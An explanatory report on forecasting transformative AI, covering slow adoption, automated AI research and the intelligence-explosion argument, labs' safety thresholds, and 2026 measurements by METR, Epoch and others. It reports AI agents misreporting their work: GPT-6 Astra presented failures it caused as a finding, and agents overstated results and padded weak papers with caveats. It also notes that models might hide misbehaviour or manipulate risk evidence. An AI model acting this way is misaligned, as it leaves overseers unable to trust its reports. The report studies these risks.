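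Even cheap and reliable systems may take a long time to change the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from adoption, which can happen only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. Their main example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since firms and regulators will want a long record of safe use.

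One reply is that digital work needs no new buildings. A company that already uses Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's programming interface can switch to Fable 5.2 by changing the model's name in its software, and get a model that completes more than twice as many RLI projects. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models reach the standard for each. However, an AI research group is unusually willing to adopt AI, and charts are easy to check.

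An international survey of executives, summarised by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, gives some support to both positions. In the survey, 78% of firms used AI. The executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the past three years and estimated the productivity gain at 0.2 percentage points a year, which they expected to rise to 0.6 points a year over the next three. AI use spread quickly, but this does not mean that firms have reorganised their work.

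Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found faster effects by looking only at agents. He measured how closely each US company's share price followed total AI agent use and compared this with 34.8 million job postings. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure predicted 2.1% lower growth in postings over six months and 3.2% over nine. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. General AI use had no significant relation to postings once he accounted for agents. These results compare companies, so they are compatible with almost no change in total employment. Share prices also reflect investors' beliefs about a company, which may include troubles unrelated to AI, although Tsyvinski found support for his measure in companies' reports of their AI use.

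AI can evidently take over individual digital tasks from people within months. Reorganising a hospital or an accounting firm, and settling who is liable for errors, will probably take much longer. Forecasters of transformative AI should account for that delay, but should not treat it as evidence that the systems lack ability.

### Missing ability, missing context or poor integration

To find out whether an agent failed at an office job because it lacked ability, information or good tools, researchers can supply what might be missing and see whether it still fails.

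Missing information cannot explain most of the failures on the RLI, because the freelancers who had done the jobs supplied the instructions and files, and reviewers checked that these were complete. Poor tools explain some of the failures. In the original tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. Brand and Burnham note that the early agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. But after the test's developers fixed both problems, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. The later rise to 41% came with new models, which suggests that the earlier ones had mainly lacked ability.

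In other cases the surrounding software is at fault. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs they searched, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. These runs should not count as failures of the model, and an engineer could fix the problem without a better model.

In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Because it had set the limit itself, it had all the information it needed to identify the cause. An error like this is much stronger evidence against general capability than a failure caused by a missing password.

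Missing context is the hardest explanation to assess. New employees also lack context, and they get it by asking. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI, the model receives one set of instructions and cannot ask the client questions, so these tests cannot measure whether it would notice that it needed to ask.

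## Why automating AI research is treated as the main warning sign

Many forecasters watch *AI research automation*, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, more closely than any other use of AI because it can create a feedback loop. An AI system that gets better at AI research can help build its own successor, which may be better at research again. AI companies are openly pursuing this. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, states the company's first goal as building an automated AI researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop".

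### The argument and where it comes from

The argument is that as AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, better systems will arrive sooner and take over still more of that work, which will bring the next ones sooner again. The people who supervise the process would then have less time to understand each system before the next one replaces it.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century* that AI would only need to automate the work that advances science and technology, not be better than people at everything. For most of history, Karnofsky wrote, a larger population had more ideas, and better ideas fed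 a larger population. That loop broke when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer, but AI could restart it because a company can copy a digital researcher as soon as it has the chips to run the copy.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into a numerical model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model tracks *effective compute*, the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of cognitive work, including research on chips and software, which increases effective compute further. Davidson's middle estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

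The fourth step depends on whether supervision can speed up as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, since agents produce more code and experiments than people can review, and researchers who stop writing code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Automation could also narrow the gap, since agents leave complete logs and a company can monitor them continuously in a way no human employee would accept.

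Chan and colleagues also give a reason to expect safety research to fall behind. Progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capability, because a system that hides its misbehaviour looks the same in a test as one that behaves well. If AI speeds up whatever people can measure, it will speed up capability more than safety.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, explains most directly why automating AI research gets so much attention. Faster AI research could very quickly bring all the other dangers on Anthropic's list, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic adds that by then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, so people would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

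### What AI researchers do

AI research includes work of both the kinds that forecasters are trying to weigh against each other.

| Part of the work | Example | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A new way for a model to learn from its mistakes | Open problem |
| Choice of experiments | Picking three of 50 ideas to test on the available chips | Open problem, but without a reliable check |
| Code | Turning an idea into a program that trains a model | Routine workflow |
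| Running and monitoring | Keeping thousands of chips working and noticing when training goes wrong | Routine workflow |
| Interpretation | Deciding whether a better score is real or due to a bug | Some of each |
| Decisions about scale | Committing months of computing to one design | Open problem, with very few attempts |

Coding is the easiest part of AI research to automate, since tests can check much of it within minutes. Most of the public evidence also comes from coding. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and largely leave out how researchers come up with ideas and choose between them.

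Running experiments is routine work for many engineers, but it is less tidy than writing code. Engineers monitoring a large training run rely on rules of thumb and make repairs while the run continues. An agent that missed a fault for a week could waste a week's use of a very expensive cluster, so running experiments requires the same reliability over many steps as other long professional jobs.

Coming up with ideas seems to be the part of AI research most like mathematics, since a good idea may come from a distant field. But experiments are a less reliable test of ideas than proof checkers are of proofs, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Choosing which experiments to run provides even less feedback to learn from, but AI systems have some ability to do it. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research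 ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

Interpreting results requires skepticism more than brilliance. GPT-6 Astra was not skeptical enough in the Epoch AI pilot, where it cut off its test subjects' answers and reported the result as a discovery. Decisions about scale are expensive, and a company may make only a few a year, so neither people nor models get much experience to learn from.

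A solved conjecture is therefore evidence mainly about an AI's ability to generate ideas, and a completed workflow is evidence mainly about its ability to write code and handle operations. Neither is much evidence about whether it can choose experiments or decide what to scale up.

### How the slowest part limits the whole

OpenAI says its agents now do three days' work for every day's work its researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). How much this speeds up research depends on which work the agents do and what has to wait for people.

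Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a project tenfold and leaves the other 20% as it was. A job that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days for the unchanged part and eight for the rest, so it finishes in 28 days. As a formula, where *p* is the share of the original time that AI affects and *s* is the speed-up of that share,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the answer is 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

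| Share of the work affected | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

In the 80% example, the work that agents don't speed up takes 20 of the remaining 28 days. Making the agents another ten times faster at the work they already do would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, while extending the original tenfold speed-up to half of the other work would raise it to 5.3. Progress on judgement tasks therefore becomes more valuable as coding gets faster.

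The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they use more code when it becomes easier to produce. They may test ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test. This can make the true gain larger than the formula predicts, but it also makes the volume of code a poor measure of progress. A reader of an analysis by Kwa, lead author on METR's original paper on time horizons, described the extreme case. If half of the original working time went on things other than coding, and every piece of useful code needed its share of that other work, then even instant coding could only double the output. A company whose code output has grown much more than that has either found ways around the bottleneck or started writing less valuable code.

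### When faster research keeps getting faster

An intelligence explosion requires more than a single speed-up, however large. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Consider the simplest case, in which AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips never changes. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI researcher. Research effort doubles. But the next doubling of efficiency also needs more research than the last. Everything depends on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes

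2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, this is 0.71, so when the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes eight and a half and the one after that six. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is ½, they take 12 months, then 24, then 48, and the feedback dies away although AI is doing all the work.

Daniel Eth and Davidson reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and argued that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The evidence is thin because researchers have to infer *r* from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips kept growing.

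That growth matters because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing are equally important, so four times as much labour with the same chips gives only twice as much research. The exponent in the formula then becomes 1/r − ½, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2, rather than 1. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last when only labour matters, but 12% more when experiments matter equally. Two forecasters who agree about how quickly ideas are running out could therefore disagree about whether there will be an explosion, because they disagree about how much experiments matter.

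Davidson replied to this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). More efficient software also lets a fixed number of chips run more experiments, and better researchers can learn more from each one. If efficiency doubles both the number of researchers and the number of useful experiments, the first formula applies again. This argument is more convincing for experiments on small models than for testing whether a method works at the largest scale, which requires a very large run.

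Cotra also points out that faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. AI's contribution then has to keep growing to sustain the new pace, unless the supply of chips also speeds up. A lab that doubled its speed would gradually slow down again if its AI tools stopped improving. Even if *r* is well above 1 today, it must eventually fall, since no program can be infinitely efficient. The formula is consistent with a burst that ends after three doublings or one that ends after thirty.

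Outsiders can't yet determine whether bottlenecks will prevent AI research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would do so, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

### The case for watching ordinary work instead

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that forecasters were paying too much attention to research. Their first argument was that AI able to do ordinary jobs would raise output enormously even if it never produced a new idea. It would in effect add a huge number of workers to the economy, and these could build more capital, such as machines and buildings. Erdil and Barnett estimated that additional capital explained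 about half of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while spending on research and development explained only about a fifth.

Second, Erdil and Barnett expected AI to spread widely through the economy before it could fully automate research. Besides reasoning in the abstract, researchers handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and manage long projects, and an AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too. If they are right, changes in routine office work and factory output are better warning signs than anything that happens inside an AI company.

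The growth argument is strong for transformative AI, although research's historical share of productivity growth may be misleading. Research contributed a fifth of that growth while the number of researchers grew slowly, so the figure doesn't show what would happen if the amount of research grew tenfold in a year.

The argument about order fits medicine or materials science much better than AI. AI researchers do most of their work on a computer and need no laboratory bench. The company that builds the system is also its first user, so it can start using it without a sales team or a regulator's approval. Anthropic gives similar reasons for focusing its tests on AI research rather than other sciences, saying that the field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess. The feedback can also begin before full automation, since speeding up 80% of the work already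 makes a large difference.

So far, events have fit the reply better than the objection. By November 2026 Anthropic expected AI to double its pace of progress, while executives surveyed at firms in several countries still put AI's effect on productivity at a fraction of a percentage point a year. But Erdil and Barnett's claim was about full automation of research, which no company has reported. They could still be right that the last few parts of research to be automated, those that call for judgement and coordination, will require systems that can do nearly any job.

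People disagree partly because some are forecasting AI's economic value and others its danger. Most of the economic value could come from ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett argue, while the greatest danger comes from a few companies whose systems improve faster than anyone can examine them.

### How the companies define the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that names a level of AI research automation at which the company should take stronger precautions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's rules are in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI still applied the existing version in *Path to Astra* on September 1. Version 3.0 of Google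 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) set out two levels for AI research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps a set of critical levels for machine-learning research and puts them in the same chapter as misalignment.

| Company | Threshold based on staff work | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
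| OpenAI, April 2025 | *High*: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. *Critical*: a superhuman research scientist | *Critical*: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

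All three companies therefore use both competent staff work and acceleration as criteria for their thresholds, and none counts discoveries. An AI system could prove every remaining conjecture on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list without crossing any of these thresholds, unless someone took the proofs as a sign of a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI's wording allows. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, objects that AI already outperforms people in narrow areas, and that if OpenAI means something more by "superhuman", it should explain what.

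Thresholds based on staff work are demanding because they require a system to do all of that work. A system that did 95% of the research at Anthropic would not meet the first test, although it might greatly speed up research. METR (2026) made a related criticism in its May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

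Anthropic's second test covers that possibility, and it is harder to meet than it sounds. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one year is therefore an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, software has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress. In Cotra's simple model, tripling the pace of software research with the same chips takes nine times as much labour.

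If AI helps with only 80% of researchers' work, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at fivefold, and a ninefold speed-up requires AI to help with at least 89%. Cotra's range is fourfold to ninefold, before she allows for ideas getting harder to find. Near the top of that range, a company could not meet the threshold with excellent coding agents alone. AI would also have to speed up much of the judgement. These figures depend on a very simple model, but they explain why Cotra considers a doubling far more significant than it sounds. She compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside, which a company couldn't achieve just by hiring more people.

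On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because a doubling counts if Anthropic will "observe or expect" it. The day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. That model also did not seem close to being able to replace the company's whole research staff.

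Expectations are worth counting because by the time benchmark scores reveal an acceleration, the research behind it is finished and some of the time for useful precautions has passed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by July 15, almost four months before the announcement, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. However, outsiders cannot check an expectation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, as Zinner notes, forecasts for future models.

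Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats from people and models, systematically test how its models tend to behave, and pursue ambitious security projects. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough to resist most state attackers, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

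The companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold. According to the forum post, outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. A review of the latest version of Google DeepMind's framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

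## What the measurements of automated AI research show

In 2026, several groups tried to measure how much of AI research can already be automated, and their results look contradictory. In one study, agents spent days on two research questions and wrote papers that experts rejected outright. In another, METR concluded that AI had probably helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before. The studies range in scope from single tasks to whole companies. The controlled ones are easier to interpret but further from what a forecaster wants to know.

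### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

AI systems do best on research tasks that have a score. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as little time as possible. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a constrained version of this task. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of the model's result and what Anthropic said about it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

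The November tests also included judgement tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review account. The failure matters because people rely on such evaluations to decide whether a model is dangerous. But a count of zero is a crude measure, because designs could improve from hopeless to nearly good enough without changing it. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were getting better at work that is hard to score.

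In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has used a dataset of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation in several evaluations, including its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Because the arguments already have ratings, a program can compare a model's verdicts with them, which makes this task easier to grade than most judgement tasks. A company could also use the ratings to train a model to agree with the raters without making it better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

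METR (2026) had only ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR added a few tests of its own, including Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR signed off on them. Given these limits, METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

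### Inventing a method and answering a question

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method that worked as well as one people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The early answer is no, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

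Epoch's test is some evidence against the view that AI will master whatever people can measure, because the gain from a training method is measurable. But each measurement requires training a model, so an agent can make far fewer attempts than it could at a proof. The test also used only one problem, which is a very small sample. OpenAI's model got no result on more than 90% of the mathematical problems in its October release, so it would probably also have failed a test that used just one of them. However, the problem in Epoch's test certainly had a solution, which gave the models an advantage.

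Two newer models, which knew of the human method from their training, did better but still did not fully solve the task. Lack of that idea was therefore probably not the only obstacle for the first two models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model calls, computing time for experiments, full web access and instructions to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

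The agents did all the engineering without human help. The reviewers confidently rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained of unprincipled choices of data and of conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The papers did best on originality, for which one scored 3 out of 4.

The agents' ideas were often sensible and very like the directions the original authors had taken, but the agents tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. When the results were negative, they dropped the ideas and presented those results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although they had time to spare and each spent less than half of its $3,000.

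The agents also had plenty of warning. Their instructions told them to get reviews from other AI tools, and in dozens of rounds of revision, none of an agent's own reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents needed to redo the experiment, but they chose the easiest response and added caveats. This weakness differs from the one in the failed workflows that Wang and colleagues studied, where agents often did not act on evidence at all.

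The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases could have led them to reject a borderline paper, but are less likely to explain a score of 1 out of 6. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. To check whether the software around the model caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the study is better evidence about which parts of research are hard for AI than about what the best agents can do now.

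Kirgis and colleagues mention two other AI-written papers that passed peer review. One, by Sakana's AI Scientist, scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. The other was accepted to the main programme of ACL, a language-processing conference, although people prepared the manuscript. Neither is strong evidence of reliable research ability, because developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

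### People working with AI

An agent that cannot finish a project alone may still make a researcher much faster. METR piloted a way to measure this *uplift* in November, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

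The pilot's design avoids some problems that affected an earlier METR experiment, which compared software developers working with and without AI. The first results of that experiment suggested that the productivity gains developers reported might be illusory, but METR later had to redesign it. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reproduces METR's reasons. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR thought their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low. Developers who ran several agents at once also could not reliably say how long each task had taken. Neither problem arose in that form in the pilot, because everyone had AI and the same task.

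The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it leaves out any gain Opus 4.6 already provided over working without AI. It also depends on how progress on the task slows over time. For example, if people can cut a script's running time from ten minutes to five in four hours, but only to four minutes 50 seconds in eight, a slightly better assistant could reach the eight-hour result in half the time, even though the final scripts would be almost equally fast. METR published the pilot as an unpolished note that had less review than its research posts.

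Researchers also rarely have a goal as clear as a script's running time. If this kind of work takes up half of a researcher's time and the rest stays the same, speeding it up 1.8-fold makes the researcher only about 1.3 times as fast overall.

### Agents at work in OpenAI and Google

Company data cover real work, including tasks with missing passwords or vague requests. OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in March and 46% in October. Success varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

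A simple division between easy coding and hard operations would predict the opposite. One likely reason for the result is that a single check is a small job, whereas code that serves a model to millions of users has to fit a large existing system. But keeping a training run healthy for a month takes many checks. If errors were independent, an agent with a 79% success rate on each check would get ten in a row right less than 10% of the time.

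The rise from 23% to 46% could reflect better models or better delegation. As researchers learn which tasks agents can handle, they may hand over more of those, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would lower it. An outsider cannot tell which effect was larger. The conditions are also hard to reproduce elsewhere, since some OpenAI researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing on coding agents in a day.

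Measures of activity are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's figure of three agent workdays for every human workday counts how long agents run, in units of eight hours, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. It doesn't show that research has tripled, since an agent that spends eight hours chasing a nonexistent bug adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also reports how many lines of code its researchers changed and how many experiments they ran. These are closer to output, but AI makes both easier to produce, so their average value may have fallen.

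### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Ramez Naam claims that extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's workplace horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. He bases this on OpenAI's data and on figures Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He also extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on September 1, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

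At OpenAI, an agent completes 46% of tasks that take a person just under three hours, but reaches 80% only on tasks that take about 12 minutes, so success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through these two points, crosses 50% at about two hours.

| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tasks | 12 minutes | about 2 hours |
| METR's tasks, best public model | about 5.4 hours | 27 hours |
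| Ratio | 27 | about 13 |

The 5.4-hour figure relies on the assumption that METR's curve has a typical slope, and the two-hour figure is a rough estimate from two data points. Even so, about half of the gap disappears when the comparison is made at 50% success.

Naam records three objections to his argument. The first is that he converted scores from a benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), into METR horizons, and the ECI may be the wrong measure. This makes little difference for OpenAI's own models, because 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, not far from the 5.4 hours in the table. The objection is stronger against the 133-fold ratio, because 26.7 hours at 80% success is about five times what METR's direct measurements of public models suggest.

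The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Naam had almost no Anthropic data to compare. But at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a lead of about 18 months, and public models show no such lead. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the top two models on Epoch's index are one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. An unreleased model could be further ahead, though probably not by 18 months.

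The third objection, that some workplace tasks are impossible (because they depend on a deleted file, for example), explains more. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On METR's typical slope, that reduces the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length but the 50% horizon only to two thirds, so impossible tasks would also help to explain why the gap is wider at 80%. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

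Familiarity with the code may matter as much. METR mostly bases its task lengths on people who are new to the task, like the contractors who took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code. OpenAI's researchers presumably estimate how long the work would take someone who knows the system. This difference could explain the whole gap at 50% success and shrink the gap at 80% to about two- to sevenfold. If so, Naam is right that forecasters should not read METR's hours as hours of an experienced employee's work, but the benchmark is off by less than a factor of 33.

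Naam's claim about growth would damage the forecasts more than his claim about level. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. None of the explanations for the gap accounts for this slow growth. A constant share of impossible tasks, for example, shortens a horizon without changing how fast it doubles. However, the rise from 23% to 46% on longer tasks nearly tripled the odds of success in seven months. Assuming METR's typical slope, that corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months, close to METR's own trend. The two results are compatible if agents improved mostly before June, or if they improved at long tasks but kept failing at some short ones for mundane reasons. A few months of data from one company are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

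### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The broadest approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster, rather than test them on individual tasks. The easiest way to do this is to ask the company's staff, and Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could influence the answers. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

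METR then investigated for itself, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

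| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last row casts the most doubt on the headline figure, because adding other companies' models lowers the estimate. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Mowshowitz notes that the results for public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The results for Anthropic's unreleased models make that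 explanation hard to maintain.

An index of benchmarks can also understate a model's ability to do AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an internal model that scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, a gain equal to about a month's progress. On a test of how well models could stand in for the company's researchers, the same model scored much higher than earlier ones, including Mythos Preview, which had scored 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal research and put little effort into giving it general skills.

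METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The public estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and readers have to rely on METR's judgment that the full evidence points to about two.

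In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The confidential version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under a twofold increase. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold increase from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it gave readers the impression that the company was well short of the threshold.

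### How short horizons and faster progress fit together

A horizon measures what agents finish without help, but researchers at these companies choose the tasks, check the results and take over when an agent fails. An agent that reaches 80% reliability only on 15-minute jobs might therefore still double a company's pace.

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the failed tasks by hand, the average task takes the researcher 15 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under 1.9 hours. The researcher is 1.6 times as fast, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds.

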